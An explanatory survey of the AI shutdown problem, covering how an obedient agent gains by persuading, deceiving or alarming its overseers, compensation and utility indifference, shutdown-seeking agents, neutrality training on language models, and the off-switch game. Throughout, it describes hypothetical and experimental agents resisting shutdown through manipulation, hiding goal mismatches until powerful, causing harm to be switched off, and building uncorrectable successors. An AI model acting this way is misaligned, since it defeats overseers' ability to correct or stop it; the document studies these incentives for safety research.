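# Incentives for an AI to shape whether its overseers want it shut down

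## Why an obedient AI can gain by changing its overseers' minds

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that stops when its overseers want it to and does not try to prevent them from stopping it. The overseers are the people whose wish or request should decide whether the AI keeps running. AI safety researchers usually start from the version of the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues.

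An AI can openly fail its overseers by ignoring a shutdown request or disabling its off switch. It can also obey every such request and still gain by making its overseers less likely to issue one.

An agent that is off achieves nothing further, so staying on helps with nearly any goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". A robot told to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct, because the task itself gives it a reason to stay on. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) break such a robot's job into acquiring the beans, operating the espresso machine, and resisting attempts to switch it off before the coffee is ready. The robot could do the last of these by changing the mind of whoever controls the switch.

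### Buttons and wishes

A button-based rule tells the AI to stop when it receives a given signal, such as a button press. An agent that loses by stopping could avoid shutdown in several ways. Soares and colleagues mention disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, building new agents that have no button, and manipulating the programmers into leaving the button alone, which is the only one of these methods that works by influencing what people think.

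The obvious repair is a wish-based rule, which tells the AI to stop when its overseers want it to stop. The AI then gains nothing by cutting the button's wire, because the overseers' wish doesn't depend on whether a signal gets through. But the AI's conduct can change the wish itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, made the general point in a short 2016 wiki entry, *User maximization*. He argues that if an AI maximises the probability that it carries out its user's instructions, and those instructions are a variable inside that formula, the designers have told the AI to get easier instructions out of the user. For an AI that would rather keep running, "carry on" is an easier instruction than "stop".

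### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, which scores running at 10 and shutdown at 0. The overseers have a 0.4 probability of asking it to stop, and it will obey if they do. If it just gets on with its work, its expected value (the average of the scores, weighted by their probabilities) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

If the agent puts some of its effort into persuading the overseers that all is well, the value of running falls by 1, to 9, but the probability of a shutdown request falls to 0.1. The expected value becomes 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1.

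A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation. Under both policies here, the agent stops if its overseers ask it to. The policies differ only in what the agent does before the overseers decide. Persuading them has the higher expected value, so an agent that chooses on that basis will try to persuade them, wait for their decision and obey it. It would have a perfect record on a test of obedience under either policy.

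Persuasion beats plain work whenever 0.9 × (10 − c) is more than 6, where c is the value the agent gives up to persuade its overseers. This holds for any c below about 3.3. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the persuasion is honest. The agent expects 8.1 whether it corrects overseers who were about to stop a sound system over a false alarm or removes the safeguard when the alarm is real.

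The result depends on how well persuasion works. If it cut the probability of shutdown only from 0.4 to 0.35, the agent would expect 0.65 × 9 = 5.85 and would leave the overseers alone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, conclude more generally that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, while one with little effect on them usually won't. A system that gets better at persuasion can therefore gain an incentive to use it, even if its goal stays the same. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the governance of AI agents, finds a similar tradeoff in the theorems on shutdown, where patience and the ability to discriminate among options make an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the shutdown button.

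### The example as a causal diagram

Much of the later work uses causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram is a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities, with arrows that show what can affect what. The example comes out as a chain:

act → wish → shutdown → reward

A second arrow runs straight from act to reward, because persuasion costs the agent something whatever the overseers conclude.

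An intervention sets the value of one node directly and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a garden sprinkler in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. Turning on the sprinkler today changes how green the grass will be tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow has no effect on the sprinkler today. The arrow therefore runs from sprinkler to grass, even though someone who only watched would see the two go together.

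We can fix the overseers' wish by hand in the same way. If the wish is fixed at "carry on", the agent gets 10 for working and 9 for persuading. If it is fixed at "stop", the agent gets 0 either way. Persuading never scores higher than working once the wish is fixed, so its whole advantage of 2.1 must come from its effect on the wish.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this kind of advantage an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent can influence its utility through some variable. On the graph, this requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility. The wish lies on such a path. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) draw a slightly longer chain for the shutdown problem than the one above. They add a second decision, whether to obey, between the human's request and the shutdown, and end the chain with the human's utility instead of the agent's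 reward.

The test gives only a yes or no answer, and *Incentives from a Causal Perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, leaves the degree of influence to future work. The test also requires someone to choose the diagram's nodes. "Wish" is a single node, but a person's wish for shutdown mixes beliefs about the AI with values, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate a person's beliefs, preferences and the AI system itself.

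### Ways to move the wish

An agent can often change its overseers' minds most easily by controlling what they know. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise a different one, U\*. They would correct it if they found out, so it gains by letting them believe that U and U\* are the same. Soares and colleagues note that it might even pursue U\* faithfully until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

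Open argument can also affect whether overseers want to shut an agent down. For example, an agent may take extra trouble to make sure that a new subsystem also accepts correction, and this may help convince the programmers that they don't need to press the shutdown button. The paper's formal model represents this action the same way as a manipulative one, since in both cases the agent gives something up and lowers the chance of shutdown. The paper uses the example to show that such actions can be innocent.

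An emotional appeal can influence people without giving them reasons. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot. The experimenters then told each person that they could switch it off if they liked. With 43 of them, the robot cried out "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. Thirteen of these people left the robot on, compared with one of the other 42. An experimenter in another room ran the robot from a script, so the study measured people's susceptibility to the plea, not what a machine would choose to do.

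Commercial chatbots offer a closer parallel. Carey and Everitt's running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it, which can shape the conversation so that the person never tells it to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps, with a language model playing the user. In 37% of cases the app answered the goodbye with a guilt appeal, a teasing hint of something still to come or a similar tactic. In controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Leaving a chat matters much less than shutting a system down, but these replies also arrive just as someone is about to end the interaction.

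An agent can also avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt note that honesty and obedience don't rule this out, because well-informed overseers have good reason not to ask for a shutdown that would do serious damage. Something similar happened in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest that followed. About 13% described dependence on the model, mostly for work, and about 27% described attachment to it as a companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about users in general. OpenAI brought the model back within days but, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), then announced that access for outside software would end in February 2026.

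The most fundamental way to change overseers' minds is to change what they value. Carroll and colleagues explain that a recommender system rewarded over many sessions has an incentive to shift its users' tastes, because users with more predictable tastes are easier to keep engaged. If an AI did the same to overseers who might shut it down, they would know everything relevant about the AI and no longer mind it.

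### Influence towards shutdown

An agent can also use any of these routes to make a shutdown request more likely. If shutdown in the example is instead worth 15 to the agent and running is still worth 10, plain work has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12. Suppose the agent can alarm its overseers, and that doing so lowers the value of running by 1 and raises the probability of a request to 0.9. Causing alarm then has an expected value of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.4, so the agent prefers it.

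Soares and colleagues proved that for any action that makes shutdown less likely but has a drawback for the agent, the agent prefers the action if it values shutdown below some threshold. That threshold is 7 in the worked example. They also proved that for any action that makes shutdown more likely but has a drawback, the agent prefers the action if it values shutdown above some threshold, which is 10.2 for the alarm just described. The incentive to make shutdown more likely is no safer than the incentive to make it less likely. An agent that badly wants its button pressed, and cannot reach it, may deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it. The first remedy researchers tried was a reward on shutdown meant to balance the two incentives.

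Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers using this incentive deliberately. The AI's primary goal would be its own shutdown, with useful work as a secondary goal. A system too weak to bring about its own shutdown would do the work, while one strong enough to escape control would switch itself off. Conitzer also notes that the AI might cause great destruction in the process, or first launch other powerful systems to make sure that it stays off. *The Law of Stop* objects that the scheme protects nobody unless developers respond to such a shutdown by ceasing to build stronger AI, which no engineer can guarantee. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* points out that if training rewards an agent for steps towards shutdown as though they were valuable in themselves, the agent may gain by staying on and collecting that reward indefinitely.

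### Incentive, intention and behaviour

The 8.1 in the example shows that the agent has an incentive to change the wish, because it would gain by its own objective. This does not mean that any real system will act on such an incentive. Carroll and colleagues, who define incentives by the reward a system receives in training, note that a system might not do so because of limited data, too little training or low capacity, among other reasons. Manipulative behavior can also arise without an incentive, as when a language model picks up manipulative phrasing from human text.

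Intention lies between the two. On the definition that Ward and colleagues propose, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were guaranteed the money, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to wreck the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be wrecked anyway. By this test, the persuading agent intends to change its overseers' wish, since if they were certain to want it running, plain work would bring 10 and persuasion 9. Nobody can apply the test to GPT-4o from its users' posts, so although the users' attachment helped to bring the model back, it may have been a side effect.

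### Corrigibility, and why the agent must still be allowed to speak

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. They ask for at least four things:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to tell the programmers about the fault.
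4. It preserves their ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The second requirement must be separate because an agent can meet the others and still violate it. The persuading agent stops on request, could keep its button working, and might build nothing that escapes control. If its persuasion is deceptive, it violates only the second requirement.

The third requirement rules out a ban on all influence over the overseers, even though a ban would be simpler. An agent that reports a broken button changes what its overseers believe, and quite possibly what they ask for next. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because withholding information is one way to avoid shutdown. Carey and Everitt add that overseers who know more about what the agent will do can catch the dangerous cases with fewer unnecessary shutdowns.

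So a definition has to separate manipulation from legitimate influence, and the sources disagree on how. Carroll and colleagues consider covertness and harm as possible signs of manipulation but find problems with both, because people are often mistaken about how a system affects them and some apparent manipulation does them good. The word "attempt" in the second requirement suggests using intention instead. Carey and Everitt prefer conditions on behaviour and its consequences because an outsider can test those more easily.

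A penalty for manipulation, added to the agent's utility function, would need the same definition. Soares and colleagues also expect such a penalty to fail because the agent would still gain from changing its programmers' beliefs, so it would have a reason to search for ways to do so that the definition does not cover. They would rather design an agent that has no reason to search, even if they expected the search to fail.

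## Compensating an agent for being shut down (2010–2015, and later variants)

Soares and colleagues compare penalising manipulation to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, has similar doubts about training an aversion into the agent. Developers could punish an agent each time it blocked access to the shutdown button, until it no longer did so. The agent might then be averse to interfering with the button in general, or only to the methods that came up in training. Thornley doubts that anyone understands such systems well enough to tell which. An agent with the narrow aversion could still use misleading arguments to talk its overseers out of pressing the button. Even an agent with the general aversion might interfere if doing so offered an unusually large gain.

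The designers compensate the agent for being shut down by giving it extra utility, so that it gains nothing by changing its overseers' minds.

### The three-step model

In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent first takes an action. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The agent assigns a probability to the programmers pressing the button after each possible first action, and it chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of a single utility function, U.

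The programmers have two utility functions to build U from. The normal one, N, is their first attempt to write down their own goals, and it may contain mistakes. The other, S, rewards shutting down. They want a combination that meets five conditions:

1. The agent has reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
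4. It has reason to build subsystems and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises N.

Influence over the programmers can violate the second condition or the third. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, leaves out the third condition because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

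The simplest combination uses N if the button stays unpressed and gives a fixed score for shutting down if someone presses it. The agent in the worked example above used this combination. Its two thresholds, 7 and 10.2, follow from Theorems 1 and 2 of the paper, whose proofs essentially compare a loss with a gain.

The agent scores s if it is shut down. In 0.6 of cases the overseers would have let it run anyway, so persuading them loses it 1 point, an expected loss of 0.6. Persuasion also cuts the probability of shutdown from 0.4 to 0.1, so in another 0.3 of cases the agent runs and scores 9 instead of s, an expected gain of 0.3 × (9 − s). The gain is larger than the loss when s is below 7. Alarming the overseers raises the probability of shutdown to 0.9, with an expected loss of 0.1 and an expected gain of 0.5 × (s − 10), so the agent does better by alarming them when s is above 10.2.

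A shutdown score between 7 and 10.2 would therefore keep this agent from doing either. If influencing its overseers takes c points off the agent's score instead of 1, the safe range runs from 10 − 3c to 10 + 0.2c, which narrows toward 10 as c shrinks. When c is close to zero, the shutdown score has to be almost exactly 10, the score the agent would get by running.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent on both sides of this balance. The agent runs a car factory. Its reward is 2 for each petrol car until the public decides that petrol cars should go and presses a button, and −2 for each one after that. The reward for an electric car is always 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after six time steps, but the agent can build nine petrol cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. It is obedient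 in that it always switches to electric cars once the button is pressed, but it lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect. When each round of lobbying delayed the press by 1.5 steps or more, people never pressed the button within the factory's 25-step life.

Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars built after the press, with each round of lobbying worth 0.6 of a step. At a reward of 1.5, the agent lobbied for a later press. At 2.0 it did not lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

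A balance that the designers fix in advance can also be upset later. Suppose they set the shutdown score in the worked example at 10, and good luck then makes running worth 20 to the agent. Plain work now has an expected value of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16, while persuasion has 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 10 = 18.1, so the agent again has an incentive to persuade. Holtman points out that letting people choose the score when they press the button doesn't help, because the agent could then lobby them about it.

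### A payment that adjusts itself

Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors of *Corrigibility*, proposed in 2010 that the agent should work out the payment for itself. This is utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, U equals N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, U equals S plus a correction f, which depends on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

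E is the expected value, and the bar means "given that". The first term gives the agent the normal utility it expects in cases where nobody presses the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts the score it expects under S in cases where somebody does, which removes its reason to cause one.

The term f depends only on the agent's first action. By the time the agent chooses its second, f is a constant that adds the same amount to every option, so the agent ranks its options as it would under S alone and shuts down when someone presses the button (Theorem 3). This also keeps the definition of f from being circular. The definition uses the agent's score under S, which depends on the second action, and the agent chooses that action by U, which contains f. But the value of f doesn't affect that choice.

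Theorem 4 concerns the agent's first action. If the button is pressed, the expected value of S cancels the second term of f, leaving E[N | not pressed, a]. If the button is not pressed, the expected value of U is the same quantity by definition. Since both cases are worth the same to the agent, it gains nothing by making either more likely, and it chooses the first action with the highest expected normal utility given that nobody presses the button.

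In the worked example, an agent that just works gets 10 if it keeps running and an expected 10 if it is stopped, so its expected value is 10. If it persuades its overseers, running is worth 9 and the compensation also falls to 9, so its expected value is 9. Causing alarm also gives it an expected value of 9.

| Score for shutdown | Work | Persuade | Cause alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 6 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
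| Fixed at 15 | 12 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Compensated by f | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The agent will not give up even a tiny amount of utility to change the probability of shutdown, but this doesn't give it a reason to leave its overseers alone. If persuading them loses no utility, persuading and working score the same, and the agent might do either. Compensation also doesn't remove incentives to persuade that come from N. If N gives 2 extra points for satisfied overseers, and persuading satisfies them but working doesn't, persuading scores 11 and working scores 10.

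### When a shutdown request carries news

Before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the compensated agent acts exactly like an agent that maximises N and believes nobody will press it (Theorem 5). That belief can be badly wrong, and Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show the consequences.

The agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's normal utility given no press is 10. Compensation gives the agent the same 10 when the arm shuts it down. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, which raises its expected utility from 5 to 10 without affecting the coin.

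An agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button could still get its programmers to shut it down whenever it has bad luck, by committing itself to do something destructive in those cases.

The reverse case is more relevant to persuasion. If an arm already exists that presses the button when a coin lands heads, the agent gains by removing it. Programmers can have the same effect as that arm. Because N may be flawed, they may want to stop the agent in response to something it counts as very good news. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent would then have an incentive to modify the programmers so that they no longer react this way.

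Adapting the worked example shows the size of this incentive. Suppose the agent's work turns out well half of the time, scoring 15, and badly half of the time, scoring 5, so that running is still worth 10 on average. The overseers dislike what the agent counts as success, so they stop it in 80% of the good cases and none of the bad ones, which keeps the overall probability of shutdown at 0.4. Only one in six of the cases where the agent keeps running is now good, and the average score in those cases is about 6.7. If the agent gives up 1 point to persuade its overseers to ignore how the work turns out, that average rises to 9. A compensated agent will therefore persuade them, and they will no longer stop it selectively when its goals conflict with theirs.

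The problem comes from conditioning on whether someone presses the button, since a press can be evidence about other things. Soares and colleagues compare the agent's reasoning to evidential decision theory, which critics accuse of recommending that people "manage the news". They suggest counterfactual reasoning as a possible fix. Later researchers followed this suggestion by defining the compensation in terms of an intervention that sets the shutdown instruction directly.

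### Systems the agent builds

Compensation fails the fourth condition outright. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the software halt the machinery safely when someone presses the button. Suppose that including this feature would lower normal utility by 0.01 points, and that S deducts 1,000 points if the machinery keeps going after a shutdown. The agent leaves the feature out. If the overseers press the button, it loses 1,000 points under S, but the second term of f adds them back, and the first term is 0.01 higher. The agent gains 0.01 points whether or not anyone presses the button, and by Theorem 6 it would do so however large the deduction was.

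The same applies to any helper or successor that the agent creates. If leaving out the compensation makes a helper slightly easier to build, the agent leaves it out, and that helper has the ordinary incentive to talk people out of shutting it down. The original agent has no incentive to persuade anyone, but it may create many systems that do.

Soares and colleagues think this problem is harder to fix than the coin problem. An agent that behaves exactly like an N-maximiser until someone presses the button will not give up any N to preserve its shutdown behaviour, so the fourth and fifth conditions are in tension. They add that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this failure but still leads agents to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Carey and Everitt find that, under the version that uses an intervention, the agent avoids creating subagents that cannot be stopped.

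Holtman claims to have solved the problem with a safety layer that can be added to any utility-maximising agent, and proves that the layer meets all five conditions in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. In a hostile universe, outside forces may be strong enough to break the safety features. Unlike a trained system, the simulated agent predicts its world perfectly and never has to learn. The five conditions may also be too weak. Holtman mentions a case from later work in which an agent provably meets all of them and is still less corrigible than people would like.

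### An agent whose only goal is to be shut down

Soares and colleagues consider an agent that wants its shutdown button pressed a failure. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building one on purpose, with shutdown as its only final goal. Such an agent has no reason to persuade its overseers to keep it running, but left to itself it also has no reason to do anything useful. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a model from 2016 in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. The agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful.

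Goldstein and Robinson propose getting work out of the agent by putting shutdown out of its reach. For example, its designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer the agent access in return for completing tasks. As long as the agent can't hack, it has to complete the tasks to gain access. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, which shows the designers that it had acquired a dangerous ability. Conitzer's safety valve uses the same approach but keeps useful work as a second goal.

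The agent might also get its button pressed by manipulating or frightening people. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish two worries, that the agent might do harm in order to be shut down and that it might persuade people to shut it down so often that it is useless. They reply that both are problems with the agent's surroundings, and that designers can correct them because a shutdown-seeking agent fails safely. For example, if an image generator produces disturbing pictures to get its users to turn it off, they do so, and the designers change the next version so that it gains less by misbehaving than by working.

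One such change is a "slow shutdown", which leaves the agent running but with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. In the worked example with shutdown worth 15, causing alarm had an expected value of 14.4 and working had 12. If the overseers respond to alarm with a slow shutdown that the agent values at 9, the expected value of causing alarm falls to 9 and the agent prefers to work. This depends on the overseers recognising that the agent provoked them. If it can cause alarm without being noticed, it still expects 14.4, so the slow shutdown gives it a reason to hide what it is doing.

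The reply also assumes that people can learn from the first failure. They can if the agent only shows them disturbing pictures, since that does little harm. But an agent that could do great damage might find that doing so is the fastest way to get shut down, and the designers would learn this only afterward. Goldstein and Robinson say that overseers can comply as soon as they notice a threat, but that only helps if the agent threatens before it acts. They leave open the possibility that nobody could design a suitable environment for a superintelligent agent. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process and then deploying agents with other goals, but the deployed systems would then lack the tripwire.

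Goldstein and Robinson object to utility indifference because they see no easy way to train the exact balance between running and stopping that it requires. Developers could more easily train a shutdown-seeking agent, by rewarding it every time it presses a shutdown button. However, such an agent may resist any attempt to give it a different goal, since it would then be less likely to shut down.

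### Why exact ties are rare

Soares and colleagues proved their results for agents that maximise expected utility, and Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class. The first concerns an agent that can lower, raise or leave unchanged the probability that someone presses its shutdown button. It resembles the agent that persuades, works or causes alarm, but it can do this without giving anything up. Under six conditions, the agent will lower the probability if it prefers to keep running and raise it if it prefers to be shut down. The conditions include that the agent looks one step ahead, likes better odds of a preferred outcome, and doesn't object to interfering with the button in itself. Thorstad objects, among other things, that a request to shut down would change what the agent expects to happen if it carries on.

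The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the second shows that a useful agent can rarely be in that position. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is exactly indifferent, the slightest improvement to one option makes it prefer that option. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It may find from 0 to 5 facts in a short life or in a long one, which makes 36 pairs of a short life and a long life. If it always prefers more facts to fewer within each length, it can be indifferent about at most 6 of the pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other.

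Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. A useful agent needs some patience, because it must sometimes accept less now for more later. But an agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second time step to 50 at the first will also give up those 50 facts to avoid being shut down in between.

So designers must make an agent break at least one of the conditions to be sure that it leaves its shutdown button alone. A compensated agent breaks the condition that its preference between two options must not depend on what other options it has. Thornley would prefer the agent to break completeness.

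### Agents with no preference about when they stop

An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options without being exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes giving agents Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the agent's whole run up to shutdown. Preferences here are patterns of choice, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it picks between them at random. For example, a fact-finding agent with POST prefers a long trajectory with 4 facts to an equally long one with 3. But it has no preference between either of these and a short trajectory with 3 facts, and improving the long or the short trajectory by any amount doesn't give it one.

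In practice, an agent can rarely be certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it might be stopped early or late, so it chooses between gambles that each include both lengths. POST therefore need not make it choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Given some further conditions, POST implies a property called Neutrality. Under Neutrality, if two gambles allow the same lengths, and one is at least as good as the other for every length and better for at least one, the agent always chooses that one, however likely each gamble makes each length.

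In the worked example, a neutral agent would not give up a point to persuade its overseers to let it run. If they stop it, working and persuading both score 0. If they let it run, working scores 10 and persuading scores 9. Working is at least as good in both cases and better in one, so the agent works. Persuading would lower the probability of shutdown from 0.4 to 0.1, but that does not affect the agent's choice.

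Under Neutrality, an agent will still persuade its overseers if doing so makes running more valuable. If the overseers it wins over also give it a larger budget, so that running is worth 11 after persuasion, the agent persuades them, and the lower risk of shutdown is a side effect. The problem with news also returns, because a neutral agent still compares gambles by taking each length as given. If overseers stop the agent in most of the good cases, it averages 6.7 when it runs, and persuading them to ignore how the work turns out raises this to 9. The agent scores 0 if stopped under either policy, so the neutral agent persuades them, as the compensated one did.

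### Training and testing neutral agents

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to satisfy POST. They had each agent play the same small task many times over, and cut its reward when it kept choosing runs of the same length. In round i the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths on offer, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of this length. Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths, and suppose the agent has chosen the short run twice. In the third round a short run multiplies its reward by 0.9, and a long one by about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. An earlier theorem shows that the policy with the highest expected reward chooses each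 length equally often and then collects as much as it can within that length.

The first agents collected coins on grids of up to five by five squares and could step on a button that delayed their shutdown. On unseen grids, ordinary agents almost always chose the same run length. The two kinds of agent trained with the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a measure of randomness where 1 is an even split between run lengths. They also collected a larger share of the coins available in runs of the length they chose, 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents.

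The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds tests on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that come closer to the question of influence. In one prompt, the model is writing a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, when the speech would score 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, when it would score 9. The model can spend effort to change these chances to 30% and 70%, but doing so lowers both scores by a point. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximised the expected score would do it and a neutral model would not.

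The models were trained only on choices between guaranteed outcomes, but the effect carried over to these gambles. Qwen's average probability of giving something up to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Both models were more likely than not to influence shutdown on more than half of the prompts before training, and on almost none afterwards. However, Llama seems to have learned something cruder than neutrality, because in a control test it was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the score for every length of run.

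In most of these prompts, the model could start "a process that alters the shutdown probabilities", and people were not mentioned. In an earlier experiment, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, was told it could influence a human overseer to make a longer run more likely. Training cut the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%. A neutral agent would never give anything up for such influence, so much of the unwanted behaviour remained. The models also only picked options from a list and did not have to persuade anyone.

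### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that neutral agents give up too much performance. In one of the coin-collecting grids, an agent has two time steps and can gain three more by stepping on the delay button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. An agent trained on the new reward presses it only about half the time, and otherwise collects what it can reach in two steps. Its loss grows without limit as the coins that require the extra steps become more valuable. The experiments' measure of usefulness doesn't include this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best possible run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

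Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to an argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you would rather have kept the money whether or not you are jailed, so you shouldn't pay. This leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely, and a neutral agent likewise ignores its effect on how long it will run.

The agent in the grid chooses at random because it can pick its run length with certainty. A deployed agent that faced uncertain lengths would not choose at random, but it would still refuse to give anything up for a longer run. In the speech example, it would accept an expected score of 6.0 when it could have had 6.5. Its users lose that half point for nothing if the early shutdown was only an arbitrary deadline, but if the overseers might have had a reason to stop the agent, the benefit is that it doesn't try to change their minds.

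## Agents that treat a shutdown request as evidence (2016 onwards)

Compensation and neutrality are both meant to remove an agent's reason to care whether its overseers stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the agent a reason to leave the decision to its overseers, because it can learn something about what they want from what they decide.

### The off-switch game

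The game has two players, a robot and a human overseer. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the overseer, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, announcing the action and waiting for the overseer to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both players get the same payoff, the value of the outcome to the overseer. She knows what the action is worth to her, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

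Suppose the action is worth either +4 or −6, and the robot thinks these are equally likely. Acting has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the overseer allows the action when it is worth +4 and switches the robot off when it is worth −6. Deferring has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, so the robot defers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse than acting directly or switching itself off if the robot's overseer is rational, meaning she allows the action exactly when its value to her isn't negative. Deferring is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad, so even a very confident robot defers under these conditions. For example, if it gives a 99% chance that the action is worth +4 and a 1% chance that it is worth −6, acting has an expected value of 3.90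 and deferring 3.96.

The proof works like a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. It requires the overseer's choice to depend on what the action is worth. If the robot treats her choice as random, deferring is a gamble between acting and switching off, and can't be better on average than the better of the two. The compensated agent had problems because it ignored in advance the information a button press would carry, whereas in the off-switch game that information is the robot's reason to defer.

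### Changing what the overseer believes

The game gives the robot almost no way to influence the overseer. It fixes her values before the robot moves, an assumption that later work on changing preferences drops. She also knows from the start what the action is worth, so the robot can neither inform nor deceive her.

Suppose she instead starts with the same beliefs as the robot. The action is worth −1 on average, so she would switch the robot off, and deferring would be worth 0. If the robot can show her evidence that reveals the true value, deferring is worth 2 again, so it has an incentive to show her. If it talks her into allowing the action whatever its true value, the expected value is −1, which is worse than being switched off. This robot therefore gains only from honest persuasion, whereas the persuading agent in the first worked example gained whether or not it was honest.

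That changes if the robot trusts its own guess more than the overseer's decision. Suppose it is 90% sure that the action is worth +4 and otherwise expects −6, so that acting is worth 3 on average. Suppose it also believes that she decides wrongly 20% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 6 = 2.76. A robot that cannot touch its off switch would still gain 0.24 by persuading her to approve the action whatever she thinks of it. Making her judgement reliable would raise the value further, to 3.6, but the robot may have no way to do that. Persuading her to approve is better than deferring only if her error rate is above one in seven.

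### Human error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an overseer who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

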